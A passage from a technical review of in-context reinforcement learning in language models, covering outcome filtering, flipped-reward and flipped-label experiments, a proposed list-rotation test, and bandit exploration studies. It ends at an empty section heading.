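Filtering attempts by outcome keeps some that turned out well by chance. This does limited harm if the reward is 0 or 1 and the aim is to succeed as often as possible, since the formula already accounts for the success rate. It can do a great deal of harm if losses and gains differ in size.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions, each of which the original policy chooses a third of the time. One is safe and always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 about half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third never pays exactly 1. If a model imitates only the attempts that earned 1, a third of its examples are gambles and two thirds are safe choices. Its average reward is

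(1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) = −0.17,

even though the safe action would earn 1 every time. More data won't help, because every gamble that the model sees is one that paid off.

Filtering did raise the chance of earning exactly 1 from 50% to 83%. The formula guarantees an improvement in that chance, not in average reward. If the filter keeps only the highest payoffs and a bad gamble is the only way to get them, filtering will teach the model to gamble every time.

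Paster and colleagues propose grouping attempts by what the agent did, so that the groups carry no information about luck, and using each group's average return. This method scored the full 1.0 in the gambling task, against −0.02 for a return-conditioned transformer. In the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, it scored 0.81 against 0.57. The averages correct for luck because they include the losing gambles as well as the winning ones.

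Errors in the reward cause similar trouble. Suppose that a scorer on Banking77 is wrong 10% of the time and the model is right 17.2% of the time. Of every 1,000 guesses, about 155 correct ones and 83 wrong ones will pass the filter, so about a third of the supposed successes will be mistakes. Monea and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy with 10% noise, but their noise test covered only prompts that included all guesses. In filtered prompts, a false success is harder to spot because nothing contradicts it.

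Luck is a smaller concern in most direct ICRL experiments. For example, a program that passes its unit tests will normally pass them again. Luck matters more when a language model assigns the score, since the highest-scoring of many attempts is likely to be one that the model scored too high.

### Successes as examples for new tasks

Researchers have also used filtered attempts to help models with tasks they haven't seen. In reinforced ICL, an early version from Agarwal and colleagues (2024), the model writes several chains of reasoning for each example problem, and the program keeps those that reach the correct answer, according to *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025). These chains worked better as examples than ordinary ones across a wide range of prompt lengths.

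Keeping only the correct attempts may not explain all of the improvement. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write ten chains of reasoning for each problem, then built separate prompts from the chains with correct answers and the chains with wrong ones. Both kinds of prompt worked better than the human-provided solutions in the dataset and better than chains written by a stronger model. The researchers suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily. The advantage of self-written chains shrank as models became more capable.

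On Banking77, by contrast, prompts with only wrong guesses helped little or not at all. Whether failures are worth keeping probably depends on how much of each one is wrong. A chain of reasoning with a wrong final answer may still contain many sound steps, while a wrong label contains none.

Agents that act over many steps show the same mixture. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) let GPT-4o-mini work through training tasks and stored only its successful trajectories. On a new task, the program retrieved the most relevant stored steps before each decision. Success rose from 73% to 89% on the household tasks of ALFWorld, from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game about combining elements, and from 75% to 79% on a set of database queries. Giving the original agent two or three attempts at each task and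 counting the best would have raised success by about as much.

Sarukkai and colleagues compare their method to reward-weighted regression, an established reinforcement learning technique. They leave out failed trajectories because these usually have both good and bad parts, and the agent would have to tell which were which before it could copy the good and avoid the bad, a problem known as credit assignment. Their main comparison doesn't include a memory that contains failures, so it can't show how much leaving them out helped.

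Successful trajectories have bad parts too. Some of them led to failures when the agent used them as examples, since an agent can succeed in spite of a poor decision. The researchers therefore scored each stored trajectory τ by the results of the later tasks in which the agent retrieved it:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢfᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ),

where oᵢ is 1 if task *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is how often the agent retrieved τ during that task. Keeping only the top-scoring trajectory for each training task raised success on Wordcraft from 64% to 72%. This is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than the original filter was, because a failure now counts against the examples that preceded it. Q is only a correlation, though, and a good example that the agent retrieves mostly for hard tasks will score badly.

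Other work on agents has found similar weaknesses. A survey of agent memory, *From Storage to Experience* (2026), reports that agents strongly tend to follow successful trajectories and can go wrong when the new situation differs slightly. Xiong and colleagues studied a driving agent whose stored trajectories were never quite optimal, and found that small errors in memory carried over into later drives. When they added noise to the agent's initial memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even though the memory stayed fixed.

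Written advice can make this worse. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which a mistaken lesson shapes the agent's next attempts, and the agent then derives the same lesson from those attempts. They address this by keeping only the raw attempts and outcomes and writing new advice for each task. A record of outcomes gives the agent some chance of discovering that its advice was wrong.

### Choosing histories that improve

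In the transformers that researchers train specifically for ICRL, filtering can apply to the training data. Algorithm distillation, for instance, uses whole learning histories, including the stretches in which the original algorithm learned badly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave better histories a higher chance of inclusion. They scored each one for stability, which falls when returns drop from one episode to the next, and for improvement, defined as

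(average return + highest return − lowest return) / (2 × highest possible return).

The filter raised average returns by 9% to 12% across four navigation problems, depending on the training method. The gains were 12% to 28% when 30% of the histories came from agents that acted at random. In simulated robot tasks, the gains averaged 12% with one method and 46% with another.

This filter is very different from one that keeps only successes. An expert that earns the maximum in every episode scores 0.5 for improvement, while a beginner that climbs steadily from zero to the maximum scores 0.75. Both are perfectly stable, so the filter ranks the beginner higher. The beginner's early failures stay in the data because the network is supposed to learn how to get from bad attempts to good ones, and successes alone contain no examples of that.

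## Why do the flipped-reward experiments disagree?

Monea and colleagues concluded that learning in their classification tests depends on correct rewards, while Kwon and colleagues saw almost the same improvement with false rewards. The results differ less than the conclusions do. With Monea and colleagues' Stochastic prompts, accuracy on Banking77 was 37.8 points lower when the prompts included every guess with inverted feedback than when they included only correct guesses. More than half of that drop came from adding the wrong guesses with truthful feedback, and inverting the feedback accounted for the other 17.6 points. On CLINC150, inverting the feedback lowered accuracy by 13.4 points.

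In both papers, models mostly did somewhat worse with false rewards than with true ones, and better than with no history at all. The results differ in how much worse, and several differences in design could explain that.

### The designs side by side

| Feature | Monea and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A new query each time | The same problem each time |
| Feedback | Words | Numbers in the main tests |
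| Can the model judge an old attempt unaided? | Often not | Often |
| Attempts in the prompt | Correct guesses only, or all guesses in some reward tests | Good and bad attempts together |
| Room for reasoning | None | Little for the main model |
| Main model in the reward tests | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
| Data per condition | 10,000 training queries, 500 test queries | 40 tasks, three runs each |

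Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, so model size can't explain why it responded to rewards in one study and not in the other. In Kwon and colleagues' ScienceWorld runs, its results with true, flipped and random rewards differed by no more than the variation between runs. Larger models may well respond differently to rewards.

Differences in how much the models could reason don't explain the disagreement either. Monea and colleagues made their model answer immediately with a valid label. Kwon and colleagues asked for code alone, or for a single ScienceWorld action of at most 32 tokens, so the models that responded more to rewards had no more opportunity to reason. In the fixed-history test, three of Kwon and colleagues' commercial models could reason before answering. Only 8 of those models' 108 improvements counted as reward-sensitive, though ties make that count hard to interpret. Reasoning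 might even weaken the influence of rewards by helping a model judge an attempt for itself. Chung and colleagues found that reasoning models make better use of worked examples from a dataset, and suggest that reasoning acts as an extra prior for interpreting them.

Statistical power may explain part of the difference. With 500 test queries, the 17.6-point gap on Banking77 has a margin of error of about 6 points. The running totals agree with it: over 10,000 queries, Llama answered 4,057 correctly with true feedback, 2,953 with inverted feedback and 2,868 with none. (Monea and colleagues give no spread across repeated runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

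Kwon and colleagues' interval for the difference between true and missing rewards on MBPP+ extends to 9.1 points, which excludes an effect as large as the 15 points Llama lost on Banking77 without feedback. But those 15 points were about half of Llama's improvement with unfiltered prompts. If Qwen's whole improvement on MBPP+ was, say, 10 points, it could have lost half of that without the test detecting it. Flipping rewards also has little effect on a problem where every attempt earns the same score, because there is no ranking to reverse.

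The wording of the feedback probably contributed to the disagreement. In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues' model was more sensitive to verbal labels than to numbers, though it was no more selective about which programs it replayed. Monea and colleagues also prompted the model to use earlier feedback to make better predictions.

The 17.6-point gap comes from unfiltered prompts, so filtering can't account for it. But failures may do different damage in the two settings. A wrong guess among 77 labels may be one the model would rarely make, whereas Kwon and colleagues' failed programs are typical of what the model writes. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) reports that recording a failed move made a model more likely to play it if the model would not have played it anyway, and less likely if the model was about to play it. If the same holds for labels, an unfiltered record of guesses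 the model would rarely make is especially harmful.

The remaining explanation, and probably the main one, is that the tasks differ. In one of Monea and colleagues' sample prompts, the correct label for "Tell me about the card PIN?" is "get physical card". A sensible reader could not work that out from the query, so the model needs feedback or a correct example to learn how the dataset's creators used their labels. In the programming tests, by contrast, the prompt contains the problem description and the attempted program, so a capable model can check one against the other. Every attempt is also at the same problem, so the model can use even a program with a false score as a draft.

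These two features are confounded, because Monea and colleagues' tests have both new inputs and hard-to-guess answers, while Kwon and colleagues' programming tests have neither. Song and colleagues provide a partial counterexample, since GPT-4.1 can check its own arithmetic in the Game of 24 and still did worse when every reward was zero.

### Ignoring a reward or distrusting it

Kwon and colleagues' programming prompt describes the rewards as unit-test success rates. If a program clearly solves the problem but the prompt lists its success rate as 0.1, a competent reader should doubt the number. A model that keeps using the program may have ignored the reward, or it may have taken the reward into account but given more weight to the task description and the code.

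A simple formula shows how similar the two can look. Suppose that a model chooses between building on program A and building on program B, with log-odds

log [P(A) / P(B)] = v + w(r_A − r_B).

Here *v* is how much better A looks from the description and the code, r_A and r_B are the rewards in the prompt, and *w* is the weight the model gives those rewards. Suppose A is the better program and its true reward is one point higher than B's.

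| Model | Chooses A, true rewards | Chooses A, flipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards, can judge the code (v = 3, w = 0) | 95% | 95% |
| Uses rewards, can judge the code (v = 3, w = 1) | 98% | 88% |
| Uses rewards, cannot judge the code (v = 0, w = 1) | 73% | 27% |

The last two models give rewards the same weight, but flipping the rewards changes one model's choices by 10 percentage points and the other's by 46. A researcher would need about 95 choices per version to detect the smaller change reliably, and about 15 to detect the larger one. The real difference could be greater still, because a contradiction between the score and the code could make a model rely less on all the scores, which would lower *w*.

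A flipped-reward test on a familiar task therefore measures whether reward can override the model's other evidence about what the task requires. It does not test whether the model can learn from reward alone. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine when rewards begin to outweigh a model's prior preferences.

This kind of resistance also occurs with instructions. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) reports cases where small models gave the conventional answer to a familiar task even though the instruction explicitly asked for something else.

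Meaningless labels reduce the ambiguity by bringing *v* close to zero. If the options are "label_1012" and "label_1047", the model has no reason to prefer either before it sees feedback. A hidden target does the same for longer answers, because the prompt shows the attempts and their scores but not the target used to score them. If changing the rewards then has no effect, the model can't be relying on its own judgement of the attempts, because it has no basis for one. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) applies this principle to ordinary examples by using only tasks on which models perform at chance without examples.

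Monea and colleagues' tests with abstract labels come close to the experiment we need. When they withheld the rewards, accuracy did not improve, whereas with meaningful labels some of the gain remained. But the abstract-label runs that succeeded used prompts containing only correct guesses, so the program had already used the reward to select them. Llama learned nothing on Banking77 from naive prompts, which include every guess, when the labels were abstract, but it hadn't learned from them with meaningful labels either. The model did learn from mixed feedback in stochastic prompts when labels had meaning, but Monea and colleagues don't report the same test with abstract labels.

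### The older dispute over labels

Researchers had a similar argument about ordinary in-context learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues tested 12 models on 26 datasets and found that random labels in the examples lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its improvement on multiple-choice tasks, though it lost nearly 10 points on classification. They concluded that models do not learn new tasks from examples in the strict sense of learning which label goes with which input. They also suggested that in-context learning might fail on any task whose labels the model could not already connect to the inputs.

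In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) used consistently flipped labels instead of random ones, labeling positive reviews "negative" and vice versa. They still scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples would fall below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models mostly stayed at or above chance. The researchers concluded that only large models can override prior knowledge.

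Wei and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and instruction-tuned models illustrates the ambiguity. Instruction tuning is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. The largest ordinary versions of Google's PaLM followed flipped labels often enough to bring their accuracy, measured against the correct labels, down to 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. But the tuned models did better when the labels were the arbitrary words "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the case of the smallest. Tuning had made them better at learning from labels, but also more reliant on the usual meanings of words. The flipped-label test showed only the second change, so it made the tuned models look worse at learning from examples.

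Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, challenged both earlier papers. They measured the probability that models gave to the correct label, which can fall a long way before accuracy changes. When a model given true labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. They attributed Min and colleagues' result to the lack of a probability measure, the use of only 16 examples and mostly small models, and the inclusion of some tasks on which performance was near chance anyway.

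Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They asked models to identify who wrote each message in a private exchange between two of the researchers. Nearly every model did better than chance, which goes against Min and colleagues' suggestion that models might not be able to do such tasks.

In other tests, models of several sizes learned flipped labels to some extent, but their confidence levelled off lower than with normal labels. Telling them about the flip helped only at first. When Kossen and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with A and B, models learned about equally well whichever letter replaced which word. They learned these labels faster than flipped ones but more slowly than normal ones. We would expect this pattern if models can learn from labels but also give weight to what they already know.

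Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly shifted to studying when examples outweigh prior knowledge. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can't override the meanings of labels, because their "semantic override rate" is exactly zero. But that rate would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both. His accuracy figures are more useful. With eight examples, flipping the labels reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 92.5% to 47.4% on film reviews, but only from 78.4% to 71.6% on detecting duplicate questions.

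The same intervention can therefore lower one model's score by 45 points on one task and 7 on another, a difference as large as the one between the results of the two groups of ICRL researchers. On duplicate questions, the model also did far better with flipped labels than with no examples (40.6%), much as models did better with false rewards than with no history.

Prior knowledge alone does not easily explain these figures, though. Llama had strong prior knowledge of the film-review task and still lost more there. The likely reason is that eight examples make a flip in sentiment easy to spot, while the rule for duplicate questions is harder to extract. A fair test must remove prior knowledge and also use a rule that is easy to learn.

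Some small models do adopt flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, learned flipped tasks on datasets that require understanding a text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that models that process images gave almost no probability to many correct counts that contradicted world knowledge. Giving the models 16 examples raised that probability substantially.

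Examples can also have too much influence. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, replicated the finding that random labels do little harm, then gave all eight examples the same label. On items that needed the other label, accuracy fell to between 0% and 12% in six models. With nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer. When Liu decoded the intermediate layers of a small Llama model, those layers favoured the correct answer almost every time, but later layers replaced it with the label from the examples. Evidently, a model can compute information that its output doesn't show.

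The parallel between flipped labels and flipped rewards has a limit that neither side of the ICRL dispute discusses much. In few-shot prompting, the label is the text that the model has to produce, so flipping it changes what there is to copy. A reward only annotates that text. A model could therefore follow flipped labels easily, by imitating the new pattern, but hardly follow flipped rewards at all, because that requires using the rewards to choose which pattern to imitate.

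### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would keep the attempts fixed, use a rule that is easy to learn, and vary whether the prompt states the goal. The task could be to rotate a list by one place. From 4 1 7 3, a left rotation gives 1 7 3 4 and a right rotation gives 3 4 1 7. Each prompt would contain twelve past attempts, six in each direction, with a score of 0.9 for one direction and 0.1 for the other. The model would then get a new list and answer once.

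The researchers would use every prompt twice, with the same attempts in the same order but with the scores swapped. The influence of reward is then

S = P(left | left scores high) − P(left | right scores high).

S is 0 if the model ignores the scores and 1 if it always follows them. A preference for one direction cancels out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses a similar swap in a coding task, reversing which feature of the answer each of two authorities prefers.

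The main comparison changes one sentence of the task description. In the hidden-rule version, the description states only that an unseen rule determines the score. In the stated-rule version, it names left or right rotation as the goal, and the scores contradict that goal in half of the prompts. A model that can't use rewards will have an S near 0 in both versions. A model that uses rewards but relies more on the description will have a high S when the rule is hidden and a low S when it is stated.

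Several controls are necessary:

- One version shows only high-scoring attempts, to check that the model can learn the rotation at all.
- Another calls the same numbers page numbers instead of scores. If S is just as high, the model is responding to large numbers and not to reward.
- A third leaves the numbers out, which shows how the model behaves by default.
- The order of the attempts varies from prompt to prompt, and both directions appear equally often in the main test, since Liu's results show how strongly models favour the answers on display.

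The researchers would then vary the disputed features one at a time: new lists or the same list throughout, verbal or numerical feedback, answering immediately or reasoning first, and models from 8 billion to well over 100 billion parameters. If S is high only with verbal feedback, for example, wording explains more of the disagreement than prior knowledge does. They would also use more than one scale for numerical feedback, because *Semantic Bandits* raises the possibility that models judge a reward against the range they expect. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,600 prompts for each assignment of scores, which is practical when an answer is only a few tokens long.

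Two further histories help distinguish between the accounts of ICRL. One contains nine low-scoring left rotations and three high-scoring right ones. The other contains twelve left rotations, all scoring 0, and a description of the rule as either left or right. The table gives the predictions, with the rule hidden except in the third column.

| Account | Six of each, rule hidden | Six of each, rule stated | Nine low-scoring left, three high-scoring right | Twelve left, all scored 0 |
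|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | S high | S lower if the description outweighs the scores | Right | Right |
| Unfiltered imitation | S near 0 | S near 0 | Left | Left |
| Filtered imitation (program removes low scores) | S high | S lower if the description outweighs the examples | Right | Default choice, with no attempts left |
| Search (one answer, no selection) | S near 0 | S near 0 | Default choice | Default choice |
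| Bayesian | S high | S lower if the description seems more reliable than the scores | Right | Right |

The history of twelve failures is the hardest test. A model that filters its own history by copying high-scoring attempts would match a reward learner in every other column, but here it has no high-scoring attempts to copy. To choose correctly, a model must respond to low rewards by doing something that appears nowhere in its history.

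Reward learning and Bayesian inference make the same predictions throughout. Telling the model that the scorer is wrong 40% of the time would help distinguish them. S should then fall if the model weighs the scores as evidence, but not if it prefers the action with the higher average score.

Kossen and colleagues' results with A and B suggest that S would be high when the rule is hidden, at least in larger models. Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that it would be low when the rule is stated. If S were low even with a hidden rule, in models that pass the first control, the case for imitation would be much stronger. Rotating a list is far simpler than writing a program, so a high S wouldn't show how much rewards contribute in realistic tasks. The researchers could find out by repeating the test with Kwon and colleagues' programs and removing the problem description from the prompt.

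## Do language models explore?

The list-rotation experiment would give the model a history in which someone had already tried both directions. A reinforcement learner has to build such a history itself, which sometimes means choosing an action because its reward is unknown. Language models are often bad at this, though the reasons have changed somewhat as models have improved.

### Bandits, regret and confidence bounds

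The usual test is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In each round the learner chooses one of several options, or arms, and sees the reward from that arm alone. Each arm *a* has an average reward μ(a) that the learner doesn't know. Regret is the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. After T rounds it is

R_T = Tμ\* − E[μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

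where μ\* is the best arm's average and aₜ is the learner's choice in round *t*.

Suppose one of five buttons gives a point 60% of the time and the other four each give a point 40% of the time. Each press of a worse button adds 0.2 to the regret, so a learner that never presses the best one has a regret of 100 after 500 rounds.

A greedy learner tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average so far. With these buttons, it will get stuck on worse buttons at least 35% of the time. There is a 40% chance that the best button pays nothing on its only trial, and an 87% chance that at least one of the other four pays on its first. If both happen, the learner never presses the best button again, because that button's average stays at zero and the other's always stays above zero.

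The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In one common form, it picks the arm with the highest value of

r̄(a) + √(2 ln t / n(a)),

where r̄(a) is the arm's average reward so far, n(a) is the number of times the learner has tried it, and *t* is the number of rounds. Suppose that after 20 rounds A has paid 9 times out of 15 and B 2 times out of 5. A scores 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23 and B scores 0.4 + 1.09 = 1.49, so UCB tries B where a greedy learner would choose A. If B then fails twice, its score drops to 1.23, just below A's new score of 1.24, and the rule returns to A. Regret under UCB grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while a learner stuck on a worse arm loses the same amount in every round.

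UCB's exploration is directed, because it picks B for having few trials. Other methods explore at random. The ε-greedy method, for instance, is greedy except that with a small probability ε it picks any arm. Language models have a similar source of randomness in the temperature τ, which divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

If a model chooses A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will choose them 91% and 9% of the time at a temperature of 2. This shift depends only on the raw scores. If two options have equal scores, their probabilities change by the same amount, even if the model has tried one a hundred times and the other never.

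### The button GPT-4 never pressed again

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave the five-button problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They wrote 32 versions of the prompt by varying five things: the story (buttons or advertisements), whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, whether it listed every past round or only summarized them, whether the model gave one choice or a set of probabilities, and whether the model reasoned first. The basic prompt listed every past press and its reward, and asked for the next button with no hint and no reasoning.

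The researchers looked for "suffix failures", runs in which the model never chooses the best button again after some early round. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 failed this way in more than 60% of its 20 runs, each 500 rounds long. In most of the others, it found the best button early and stayed with it.

Those lucky runs can hide the problem. In runs of 100 rounds, GPT-4's median reward with the basic prompt was higher than UCB's, even though the model never pressed the best button in the second half of five of the ten runs. Most of the runs by Song and colleagues and by Kwon and colleagues last 50 episodes or fewer, so a good score in them is weak evidence that the model would keep looking for something better.

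The only combination of model and prompt that avoided both suffix failures and the opposite fault of pressing every button about equally often was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's number of presses and average reward, and step-by-step reasoning. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds each, it had suffix failures in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when given the raw history instead of the summary. That is about one run against five, so the difference could be chance, and the raw-history version had the higher median reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' conclusion that the summary is essential is therefore less secure than their finding that most prompts fail.

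Summarizing the history made GPT-4 more consistently greedy. With the raw history, it pressed the button with the best average in only 52% of rounds. With a summary but no hint or reasoning, it did so in 99% of rounds, but it still had suffix failures in six runs out of ten. GPT-4 evidently had trouble working out from the raw history which button was ahead, and once it had that information, it rarely tried the others.

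Newer models can identify the best option from past rewards without help. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models a raw history with equal numbers of trials for each of five arms and asked which arm had the best average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly, especially with long histories, while GPT-5 mini was right every time. This is good evidence that a model can read rewards from its prompt, but not that it can explore, because the researchers had already chosen which arms to try.

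### Greed or repetition

A model that keeps pressing one button may be following its rewards too closely, or it may be copying the most common choice in its prompt. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two habits in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers wrote histories of random choices among ten buttons, then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, chose the repeated button 96% of the time. The largest, with 27 billion, chose it 14% of the time and mostly preferred the button that had given the best rewards.

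The small model behaved as the unfiltered version of the imitation account predicts. The large one used its rewards but explored too little. The two larger models tried an average of 6.5 of ten buttons over 50 rounds, and with 20 buttons the largest tried only 9. Without step-by-step reasoning, models of all three sizes tried about a quarter of the ten buttons. A greedy learner still learns from reward, so poor exploration is weak evidence against the reward-learning account.

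Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found the same rigidity in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek, which had to answer in a single token. In each run, the models chose between Planet X and Planet Y for 100 rounds. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time and the settings allowed little randomness, each model chose one planet in at least 80% of rounds in at least 90% of its runs. This did not reduce their expected reward, because the planets were equally good. When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds. But they nearly always tried X first anyway, so their bias favored the better planet. The test would have been harder if Y had been the better planet.

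Models can also commit early to the wrong option. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents repeatedly chose which of two other agents should handle a task. They tended to settle on one within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse of the two.

### Names and negative numbers

*Semantic Bandits* shows that option names can easily stop a model from exploring. The model chooses among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main comparison, the rewards have no noise, and the prompt gives the average reward seen so far for each option. The names are either meaningless strings or the ranks "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading version, "Highest" has an average reward of 25 and "Lowest" has an average reward of 75.

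The table shows the range of regret across three stories (a bandit, a farm and a clothing shop). A regret of 0 means always choosing the best option, and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Learner | Meaningless names | Accurate ranks | Misleading ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
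| UCB (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With meaningless names, Qwen and Gemini did as well as UCB. This was an easy test of exploration because the rewards had no noise, so a learner needed to try each option only once. Trying each option once and then staying with the best would give a regret of exactly 0.15 over ten rounds. The result shows that these models will try every option on a short list, but not that they can judge how often to try an uncertain one.

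When the ranks were misleading, Qwen and OLMo mostly chose "Highest" and kept choosing it. OLMo's 1.00 in the clothing shop means that it chose the worst option in every round of all ten runs. Relying on the names let the models beat UCB when the names were accurate, but a learner that never tests the names can't tell whether they are. Gemini did fairly well despite the misleading ranks, though its regret rose to 0.56 in the clothing shop when misleading descriptions replaced them.

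Negative rewards made the models explore more. Subtracting 100 from every reward turns 75, 50 and 25 into −25, −50 and −75, which leaves their order and the gaps between them unchanged. A greedy learner or UCB would make the same choices with either set of rewards once it had tried each option. In a separate test, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was below zero, but Gemini showed this effect in only one setting.

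The models seem to compare a reward with what they expect a good reward to look like, and to stop exploring once the number is positive. If so, a surrounding program could make a model explore more by lowering every score by the same amount, without giving it any new information about which attempts were better.

### Newer models and larger spaces

A model choosing among five buttons can explore by pressing a different one, but when the possible actions are programs or molecules, it has to propose something worth trying. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tests this in a simulated laboratory where each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, giving 160,000 candidates. The agent has 60 measurements, each with an error of about 7%, and names one candidate at the end. Only 7% of candidates work, and the program rejects orders for the rest.

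Each measurement can test a new candidate or re-test an old one. A high reading may be luck, so a repeat isn't necessarily a failure to explore. The table compares five models, using little or no reasoning, with a simple rule. The rule tries one-letter changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate at a fixed rate. One set of values is artificial, and the other comes from a real protein, GB1, with the letters scrambled so that models can't recall the answers. The best possible score in both is 8.76.

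| Agent | Re-tests, artificial (%) | Final score, artificial | Re-tests, GB1 (%) | Final score, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9 | 7.62 | 63.3 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 7.70 | 91.9 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0 | 7.76 | 96.0 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1 | 7.67 | 19.4 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 7.69 | 11.1 | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 23.8 | 7.87 | 0.9 | 6.09 |

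On the artificial problem, every model did worse than the simple rule. On GB1, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the rule, though Karim and Keon consider that lead uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested so little on the artificial problem that it often picked its winner based on a single lucky reading. The three models that re-tested most still used half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats when the readings were exact and repeats gave no new information.

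The models seem to re-test candidates because they run out of new ones to try, although the behavior looks like the small Gemma model's copying habit. When the prompt listed some untried candidates, all three models re-tested less, and on GB1 Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek closed most of their gap to the simple rule. Without the list, these two had tried on average only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. A running summary of past readings, like the one GPT-4 had in its one success with the buttons, changed the re-testing rate by at most five percentage points.

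Language models can suggest good options to try when the options have meaning. Harris and Slivkins had models suggest short lists of films or paper titles for a standard bandit algorithm to choose from, and the algorithm did much better with these lists than with lists made without a language model.

Reasoning about exploration does not reliably lead language models to explore. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose a small number of chemistry and protein experiments. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. Yet they avoided uncertain regions more than a purely greedy statistical method did, and chose experiments close to those already in the prompt. Another model rated how strongly their reasoning showed an intention to explore,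 and these ratings did not correlate with how new their choices were.

Akke and colleagues call this "context-stickiness", and they think it may explain why some agents seem insensitive to shuffled results. Shuffling changes which result belongs to which experiment but leaves the same experiments in the prompt, and the model stays near them either way. This could also explain Kwon and colleagues' findings with false rewards, since their prompts contained the same kinds of attempts whatever the labels. A model can be sticky in this way and still respond to results. In Akke and colleagues' experiments, the models' beliefs changed more in response to new data than a rational learner's would.

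*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that measures separately how well an agent gathers evidence and how well it uses that evidence. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. The agent tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without reward, then names the biased one. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from wrong conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poorly chosen tests by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model chose worse tests than people did.

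The best strategy in that game is to keep testing the button that seems most likely to be biased, so the models' weakness was not simply a lack of variety. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) also reports that more exploration doesn't reliably improve results. One model it tested made about 24 times as many probes as another, and models that explored less sometimes did much better.

Some of the evidence is positive. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that reasoning models combined directed and random exploration in a two-armed bandit, much as people do.

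### Instructions, temperature and training

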